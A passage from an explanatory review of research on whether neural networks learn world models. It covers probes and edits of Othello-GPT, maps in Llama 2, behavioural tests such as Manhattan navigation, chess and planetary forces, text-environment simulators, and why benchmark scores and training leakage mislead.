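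For a board with $N$ legal moves, they compared the network's top $N$ choices with the correct set and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. Each wrong choice adds two errors, because it also displaces a legal move. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the full set of moves was right for at least 94% of the boards. The average was even lower, at 0.06, on altered boards that no legal game could produce. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so these results are hard to explain by memorization.

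Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler edit:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $x$ is the list of internal values at a layer, $v$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ is now the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors per board, and erasing a disc gave 0.02. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board, though it does not show how the network computes it.

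Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then used a linear mapping to align one model's internal values with another's, and found similarities of 69% to 97%. They regard these results as much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided.

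It is better seen as weaker evidence, because two models can resemble each other without either containing a board, and Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the internal values to see whether the moves changed. They also compared versions trained on only 20,000 games. On the random games, those versions produced illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common was not an accurate representation of the game. The replication does show that many kinds of model can learn to make legal moves.

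### Maps and concepts in language models

Othello has exact rules and a state that researchers can check, but ordinary text describes a much larger world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models represent the locations of real places. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, but only 36% within New York City. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in the years when historical figures died.

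Such a probe could succeed without a map in the model. If the internal values only recorded which country a place was in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates and put every place near the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than the place itself, which would be 50% for random guesses. This error rose from 7% to 16% for the omitted countries. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction but not at the right distance. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents geography itself.

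Word statistics may be enough to produce such maps. *Static embeddings* give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that probes on static embeddings can also predict coordinates and years of death. The language models often did better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century, not at ordering them within those groups. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that this works because names of nearby places tend to appear together in text, and a model that learns from how often words occur together will arrange them as a curved map.

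Such a map may not count as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because the data already contain a rough version of it. But for reliability, whether the model uses the map matters more than where it came from. Gurnee and Tegmark give only limited evidence that the model uses it. They fixed the value of one neuron that tracked time in the smallest Llama 2 model, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. A test closer to the Othello edits would move a city on the internal map, then check whether the model's answers about distances, neighbours and time zones all changed to match.

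Causal evidence also comes from a model that the public has used, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes work from 2024 in which researchers found millions of *features* in this model. Features are directions in the model's internal values that correspond to particular things or properties. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

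This shows that the feature can control what Claude writes, and because it responds to both words and pictures, it is unlikely to be a simple association between words. However, a value ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, and there are no correct answers to check the resulting text against, whereas the Othello edits tested a precise prediction that could have failed. The feature also represents a concept rather than a changing state that the model has to track. Claude 3 Sonnet is now an old model. Beckmann and Queloz themselves think that such representations exist alongside cruder shortcuts.

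### Many narrow rules

Closer study of Othello-GPT has found many shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule that researchers identified in one neuron in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the model's internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". It does this regardless of whose discs they are, so it is sometimes wrong and other neurons must correct it. The rule also applies to only one part of the board, whereas a person who understood Othello would use the same rule everywhere. Researchers call a large collection of such rules a bag of heuristics.

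Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree for each neuron, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how active the neuron will be. In the sixth of the network's eight layers (layer 5 in their numbering, which starts at zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that matched one pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. Away from the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to almost zero in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but the effect is small, so other mechanisms contribute too.

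Arithmetic in ordinary language models looks similar. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B. In the 8B model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple numerical patterns. One neuron, for example, makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely.

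Vague rules can give an exact answer when they are combined. Suppose a second neuron favours answers between 130 and 160, and a third favours answers that end in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still got many of these sums right because other patterns supported the correct answer. It also had relevant neurons for the sums it got wrong, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

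These models answered without writing out any steps, and they treated a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 reasoning model does a long calculation, although it may still describe how the model does the small sums within it.

### How narrow rules can compute a board

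Both accounts of Othello-GPT can be true, since one concerns what the network represents and the other concerns how it computes that representation. Some neurons compute parts of the board from the moves, and others use the board to find legal moves. The representation of the board can be accurate, and edits to it can work, even if every neuron that computes or uses it follows a narrow rule.

The network's design also makes narrow rules a natural solution. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT would need about 60 layers to make these updates one after another for a full game, and it has only eight. It has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, with many computations done in parallel. But Singh and colleagues mention other research that found circuits tracking changes of colour without such rules,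 so narrow rules are probably not the whole mechanism.

Not every prediction depends on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which its representation of the full board became correct. A simpler rule may be enough at that stage, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But when they edited the network's representation of the board in these late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with 0.11 errors per board compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the full board and a simpler rule.

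The two accounts differ more in what they imply about new situations. A general rule for trapping discs works on every part of the board, including parts that rarely matter in training, whereas separate rules for separate squares work only where the network has had enough training examples. Random games provide examples for almost every part of the board, and the same local patterns occur in games with different openings. This may be why Othello-GPT still worked when trained without a quarter of the openings. Researchers can look for the remaining gaps directly by testing the outputs of Othello models.

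### An unevenly learned quantity

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, traced uneven performance to a quantity that small networks had learned only in part. In each round, a network receives four weights, each in one of five slots. The round is low if the weights in the first slot total 12 or less, high if they total 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high round turns a hidden switch on, a low round turns it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next round has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high, and these chances are reversed when it is on. The network is trained only to predict the next round's category, so it is not directly trained to add up the weights.

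After training, a linear probe could read the first slot's total in 97–98% of cases, up from 26–37%. For the other four slots, the probe's accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a variant of the task where any slot could matter, the probe could read all five totals. This may partly explain why Othello-GPT represents the board so completely, since any square can affect which moves are legal.

The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. Flipping the switch changes the probability by the same amount, so in the worst cases the networks behaved as if the switch were in the wrong position. In a later set of runs, 92% of the misread categories came from boards with totals of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, which make up only 4% of possible boards. Any slightly inaccurate total would cause mistakes near the cutoffs,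 much as a small shift in probability changes answers that were nearly tied.

Some networks also learned to output the totals, and feeding these into the prediction reduced the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Even with exact totals as input, accuracy depended on their format. Networks misread at most 2 boards when each possible total had its own input unit, but between 10 and 317 when the total was given as a number.

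Further training could also damage a correct calculation. Tsiokos took three networks that computed the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained them on the prediction alone. After a single update, they got 393, 5 and 518 cases right. With updates a tenth of the size, they still got at least 1,468 right, so the damage depended heavily on the size of the updates.

These networks have about 40,000 weights, are not language models, and read their input differently from the transformers behind current systems. Tsiokos ran each condition only three times and could not explain 19 of the 42 sequence-specific failures he examined in detail. No one yet knows whether large models learn intermediate quantities in the same uneven way. The result on further training would be the most important one to check, because developers routinely train capable models further for new purposes.

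## Testing world models by behaviour

Probing a network requires access to its internal values, which the companies behind the leading closed models keep private. Finding a map or a board inside a network also doesn't show how well the network will perform in an unfamiliar situation. Behavioural tests use only a model's output. A model can pass the most obvious test, which checks whether its next step is legal, even if it has learned almost nothing about the domain.

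### Why legal next steps prove little

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid and continue until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only restriction is that nobody can use a full column.

Suppose a model of this game picks one of the seven columns at random. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full in one of 1,001 cases. All seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions, and in those positions every choice is legal. The model therefore scores above 99% without keeping track of the board.

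Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if its next-step predictions are exactly right after every possible sequence. But a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering the rules, because two different positions can allow the same moves for a long time before their legal moves differ. In Connect-4, for example, one pair of positions has about 8.8 × 10²⁷ different sequences of 29 moves that are legal from both.

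A high legal-move score is stronger evidence of a world model when the rules allow fewer moves. Few moves are legal at any point in Othello, so Othello-GPT's near-perfect score is much better evidence than the same score in Connect-4.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their tests apply to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from the true state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the model accepts after the sequence $s$. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each token a probability above 1%.

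The *compression* test takes two sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to the same state. Since the same things can happen next, the model should accept the same continuations after both:

$$L^m(s_1) = L^m(s_2)$$

Compression precision is the average share of pairs that pass.

The *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B^W$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B^m$ the corresponding set according to the model. Then

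$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|}$$

A difference between two positions is a continuation that is legal in only one of them. For example, if the first Connect-4 column has three free places in one position and two in another, dropping three discs there is legal only in the position with three. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. The random player accepts every continuation after every sequence, so it passes all the compression tests but has a recall of zero. A sound model has to do well on both kinds of test.

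The compression test is strict because a single disagreement fails a pair. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations of 40 tokens for each pair, which gives 1,200 chances to fail. A model that was inconsistent on one token in 1,700 would therefore fail about half the pairs. A low score shows that a model is inconsistent, but the inconsistency may be rare.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained on directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another learned from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic.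 A third learned from random walks.

They then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and they checked whether the model still completed a valid route.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
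| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The shortest-route model did very well by ordinary standards. Between pairs of places it had not seen in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But when each step had a 1% chance of a detour, it completed only 69% of routes. Its training routes average about 40 steps, and about two-thirds of routes that long would have no detours, which suggests that the model hardly ever recovered from even one.

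The random-walk model was far more robust, so varied training data seem to have given it a better map. It also had a larger network than the shortest-route model and 39 times as much data. But the noisy-route model did no better than the shortest-route model, despite also having the larger network and 14 times as much data. Variety is therefore a more likely explanation than size, although the random-walk model had nearly three times as much data as the noisy-route one.

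Some of the low distinction scores may reflect good navigation. A model that has learned only shortest routes should give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test then counts that turn as illegal under the model. This explanation doesn't apply to the detour results, because there the model only had to complete a legal route.

The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's directions. They started from the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. Even the random-walk model's map had many impossible streets, including some labelled north-west that ran east. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much cleaner, so they concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

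*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes this conclusion. It found a highly accurate map of Manhattan in the internal values of the same random-walk model, and changing those values showed that the model uses the map to navigate. The errors came from the mechanisms that locate the model on its map and guide it from there. The behavioural test correctly detected a fault, but it could not show whether the fault lay in the map or in how the model used it.

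The fault isn't inherent in transformers either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the same random walks with a different objective and got a map closer to the real one. That model also handled detours on unfamiliar routes best.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. It also completed at least 96% of games legally, however often the researchers replaced its moves. Probing and behavioural tests therefore both indicate that this network has a good model of the game.

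The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. Replacing 1% of its moves reduced the share of legal games from 100% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 5%. Experts make only a small share of the legal moves available, so copying them gives a network little training in which poor moves are legal.

The paper's only test of general-purpose language models is a puzzle about three people and three seats. In the ordinary task, the clues determine who sits where. For the compression test, the researchers wrote two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. They asked the model whether each of up to five further statements was consistent with the clues. The model failed if it gave different answers for the two sets.

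GPT-4 solved every ordinary puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Llama 3 70B scored 0.98 on the puzzles, 0.25 for compression and 0.57 for distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53.

These results are weaker evidence of an incoherent world model than they appear to be. The compression test asks about clues that may allow several arrangements, which is harder than solving a puzzle with one answer. Small errors also compound. If a model judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, the two answers in a pair would agree 73% of the time, and all five pairs would agree only 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. Giving the model the same clues twice would show how much of the disagreement was random, as *JudgeSense* did for judges.

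### What a model learns from a few examples

People often adapt trained models to new tasks, so another way to test for a world model is to see how a trained model generalises from a little new data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this test an *inductive bias probe*. Despite its name, it does not read the network's internal values.

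Suppose a network has learned to predict movements along a line with five positions. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 sequences, each labelled according to where it ends. If the network generalises by position, it should give the same label to two new sequences that end in the same place. Repeating this with 100 random labellings gives two scores:

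$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big)$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the label that the retrained network predicts for the sequence $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ is the true state. R-IB measures whether the network predicts the same label for sequences with the same state, and D-IB measures whether it predicts different labels for sequences with different states. The researchers rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

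On the five-position line, every network tested always chose a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that updates an internal state after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves seemed to give no advantage.

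Other results in the same paper show that learning Othello moves did help with tasks about the board. When the task was to say which colour had more discs, the network that had already learned Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, and one that started from scratch reached 75.4%. The first network also did better on two other questions about the board. The probe may have missed this because it gives every board an arbitrary label. A network with a good representation of the board would probably give similar labels to two boards that differ by one disc, and the D-IB score penalises this even though it is sensible.

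The paper's explanation of what the networks learn is more convincing. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Training a network to predict legal moves does little to reward learning more than which moves are legal, and Connect-4 exposes the same weakness in the legal-move score.

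### Planets and the law of gravity

For the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model's only input was the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force:

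$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To see whether the transformer had made the same step, the researchers trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor.

They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, including

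$$F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple program that received the true masses, distances and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples, which they call galaxies, were random selections from one retrained model's predictions on one test set, and a fixed model can't follow five different laws on random selections from the same data. The formulas more likely changed because the predictions were too poor for any short formula to fit well.

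The comparison program also had an advantage. A light planet's mass cannot be worked out from its orbit, since a planet twice as heavy would follow the same path. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the paths. The formula was still wrong, although this time it made the force grow with one mass and shrink with distance. The comparison program's advantage therefore does not overturn the central finding that the transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but could not use what it had learned to predict forces.

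A small test in the paper's appendix used three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could certainly state Newton's law, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and each model had to write out hundreds of small decimals as text. The test shows that they did not apply the law unprompted. A fairer test of whether they could apply it would let them write and run a short program, as current agents routinely do.

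#### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. A linear probe for the coordinates of the trained tokens reached an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

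Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves instead of tokens. This made small errors build up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with tokens.

It still did not represent forces well. With the past 100 positions available, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers restricted its view to the last two positions, the result reversed, and the R² for force rose to 0.999. Two positions are enough to continue an orbit if the network can work out the acceleration $a_t$, because

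$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $x_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps.

This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent force when its design favours doing so, and that Vafa and colleagues had not found a general limit. But the evidence for a "Newtonian" network is weaker than the R² suggests. In the equation, acceleration is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, so a linear probe should be able to read its components from almost any network that predicts well from two positions. The simulated sun always had the same mass, so the network did not have to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not repeat the original behavioural test, in which the network had to predict forces after a little further training.

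The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse is a sensible way to predict an orbit, and it is a failure only if the goal is to predict something else, such as a force. Researchers who claim that a network lacks "the" world model should therefore specify which model they mean, and for which tasks.

### Chess against an adversary

A model that fails only in rare positions will pass most tests based on typical games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore searched for failures directly. They trained 24 small transformers on chess games and tested them against adversaries that make only legal moves. At each turn, the strongest adversary looks one step ahead and picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. An adversary wins if the model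 makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

A model is *sound* if it never breaks the rules, and none of the 24 models was sound. One chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. At that rate, a model that made 75 moves per game would break the rules in about 1.5% of games, but this one broke them in 91% of games against an opponent that moved at random. Most of these failures probably happened because the games ran too long. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and models of this kind suddenly became unreliable beyond that length, which would not happen to a player who understood the rules.

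These results complicate the lesson about varied data. Against the strongest adversary, a model trained on 16 million human games failed a little under 40% of the time, while one trained on 10 million random games failed 97% of the time. About half of the random-game model's failures were false declarations that the game was over. When Balogh and Jelasity began with 60 random legal moves, the human-game model's failure rate rose to 86%. Its apparent soundness had depended largely on staying close to the kind of games it was trained on, though it still failed less often than the random-game model.

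Balogh and Jelasity also trained half of their models to report the board while predicting moves. With the larger datasets, a linear probe could then read the board almost perfectly, but the models predicted illegal moves about as often as before. They conclude that the board has little causal role in the predictions of most of these models. However, they read the board from the last layer, where a network may already have finished using it. They also did not edit the board inside the network to see whether the moves changed, which is the test that produced the stronger evidence from Othello-GPT.

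### Simulating text environments

The most encouraging results come from language models trained to simulate an environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a history of actions and responses in a text-based environment, then asked them to predict the environment's response to a new action, word for word. The environments include household tasks (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

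They also checked whether predictions stayed accurate over whole tasks. An AI agent worked through a task inside the simulation, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. The table shows the average ratio over seven agents, with Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator.

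| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples in the prompt (% exact) | Qwen2.5-7B, after training (% exact) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |

A small model can therefore learn to simulate a simple world very well. The ALFWorld simulation also stayed reliable in types of room that the model had not seen in training, so it had not just memorised layouts. The researchers did help the model by giving it a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld. The comparison with Claude is also uneven, because Claude saw only three examples and could predict the right event in the wrong words.

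The online shop was harder to simulate because a search can return almost anything. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Agents still succeeded more often when they could test a purchase in the imperfect simulation before committing to it. With up to two tests, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, and GPT-5's from 51% to 53%.

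Li and colleagues also tested the effect of varied data more fairly than the Manhattan study did, because they kept the amount of data the same. They trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 attempts by each of four agents. For agents that had supplied no training data, the mixed simulator raised the average consistency ratio from 0.83 to 0.91. For agents that had supplied data, it made little difference (0.81 against 0.79).

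High average accuracy can still hide a weakness if most actions leave the world unchanged. *EnvSimBench* (2026) scores steps that change the world separately from steps that don't. Seven leading models with reasoning switched on, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the resulting state correctly in 99–100% of cases where nothing changed, but in only 19–25% of cases where something did. A model that always predicted "no change" would score perfectly on the first kind of step, so only the second kind is a useful test of a world model. These results don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who trained small models specifically as simulators, because the seven models had no such training.

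### From small networks to frontier models

The map, orbit and chess networks have between 86 million and 1.5 billion weights, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. A network can choose legal turns almost every time and still fail after one detour, so a high score on predicting next steps can't by itself establish that a model has a sound world model, whatever the model's size.

The failure rates don't carry over in the same way, even from one small network to another, because they depended heavily on the training data, the number of past positions a network could use, and the way it received coordinates. A general-purpose language model has also learned from descriptions of mistakes and how people corrected them, and it can write down the current state, check it or run a program, which none of the small networks could do. A frontier model's reliability on a map or a game therefore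 has to be measured on that model, with the tools it would normally have.

Few studies have done this, and their results are mixed. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models give probabilities that are consistent with one another. For example, if a model gives a 30% chance of rain, a 50% chance that a train is late if it rains, and a 10% chance that it is late if it doesn't, the model should give a 22% chance that the train is late overall. Unlike the seating puzzles, the test separates lasting inconsistency from the effects of rewording. Two of the seven models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

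In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to use a random walk in the prompt to work out how a set of states was connected, and then use that structure. Frontier models did better than open-weight ones, especially when the states lay along a line. Telling them more about the layout improved their results, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working it out.

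Researchers can also ask a language model to write down its world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) found that only 28 of 134 valid game models written by current language models matched the reference exactly. Most of the differences were extra structure, not missing parts. On some games, five language models all differed from the reference, probably because the game could reasonably be described in more than one way. In more open-ended situations, 10 of 11 world models written by Claude included an element of chance, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

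## What a benchmark score does and does not predict

Most people choose a language model by its benchmark scores and hope that a model with a high score will also do well on their own task. Scores are quite good at separating a strong model from a much weaker one, but poor at predicting how often the stronger one will be wrong on a particular task.

### A score is an average

Suppose a benchmark tests ten skills with equal numbers of questions, and a model gets 95% on nine of them and 25% on the tenth. Its overall score is (9 × 95 + 25) / 10, or 88%. On a task that uses only the tenth skill, the model will get 25%, the same as guessing on four-option questions.

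In general, let $a_k$ be the model's accuracy on skill $k$, $w_k$ the share of the benchmark that tests this skill, and $v_k$ the share of the user's task that needs it. Then

$$\text{task accuracy} - \text{benchmark score} = \sum_k (v_k - w_k)\,a_k$$

The difference between a model's benchmark score and its score on a user's task is zero if the task needs the same skills in the same proportions as the benchmark, or if the model is equally good at all of them. Neither is likely when the model has a jagged frontier and the task is specialised.

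The margin of error often reported with a score describes how far the score would move if the testers drew another set of questions with the same mix of skills. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the 88% score is about one percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 86% to 90%. Adding more questions would narrow the interval around 88% but would not move it closer to 25%.

A very high average score limits how bad the worst skill can be, but only if that skill makes up enough of the test. If the score is $S$ and the skill's share of the questions is $w$, the lowest possible accuracy on it is $1-(1-S)/w$, or zero if that is negative. For a skill that makes up a tenth of the questions, a score of 99% guarantees at least 90% accuracy, but a score of 88% is possible even with every question on that skill wrong. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If they counted equally, a model that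 failed every question in one subject and answered all the others correctly would score 98%.

Separate scores for each subject are more useful than one overall score. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has its own scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score. Software engineering is itself a mixture of skills, so the model with the higher score can still be weaker at some of them.

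A model can score well on a benchmark even if most of its answers miss something. The main score on the business-case benchmark in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* is the share of items an answer satisfies on a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% on this measure but satisfied the whole checklist on only 49.6% of questions. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the figures were 81.6% and 32.0%. A large gap is expected, because a model with an independent 88% chance of meeting each of six requirements would meet all six only 46% of the time. Requiring every item is probably too strict for open-ended questions, where a good answer may leave out something the instructor mentioned. Someone who will edit the model's draft can go by the main score, but someone who plans to send it out unread should look at how often the model satisfies the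 whole checklist.

### Training leakage

Training leakage, where a model has already seen part of the test, can also make a score misleading. Suppose 40% of a test's questions were in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the others. It will score 80% on the test and 70% on new questions.

Computer scientists have often found questions from popular benchmarks in training data, and such leakage may explain GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to 80% on new inputs for old programs. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, looked for leakage in material that economists use. They sampled 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description, and asked it to write the rest. It reproduced the second half exactly for 344 bills.

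A researcher who wants to know whether a model could have forecast past events might tell it to ignore anything that happened later, but that instruction doesn't remove memorised text from the model's weights. When Ludwig and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard information from after each bill's introduction, it still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly. In the same test on 10,000 financial news headlines from 2019, GPT-4o reproduced 60 without the instruction and 73 with it. The increase could be chance, but there was no sign that the instruction helped.

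GPT-4o may have learned something from a bill without being able to recite it, so it could have seen many more than 344 bills. Some of the 344 descriptions could also be good guesses, since descriptions of bills are full of set phrases and some are short. The count is therefore not an estimate of how many bills the model had seen. Bills introduced after GPT-4o's training ended would make a natural control, since any exact completions there would have to be guesses.

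Ludwig and colleagues also found that the other completions resembled the originals more closely than two randomly chosen bills resemble each other. This adds little, because any sensible completion of a description's first half will stay on the same subject. A sensible completion of the description about the boundary of Crater Lake National Park, for example, will be closer to the original than to a bill about health insurance.

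In a separate test, GPT-4o had to predict from the description alone whether each bill would pass. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Ludwig and colleagues regard this as accurate and attribute it to leakage, but always answering "fails" would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate. GPT-4o's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it remembered the outcomes. A better test would count how many of the bills it expected to pass did pass, or check whether it predicted better on the descriptions it had memorised than on similar ones it had not.

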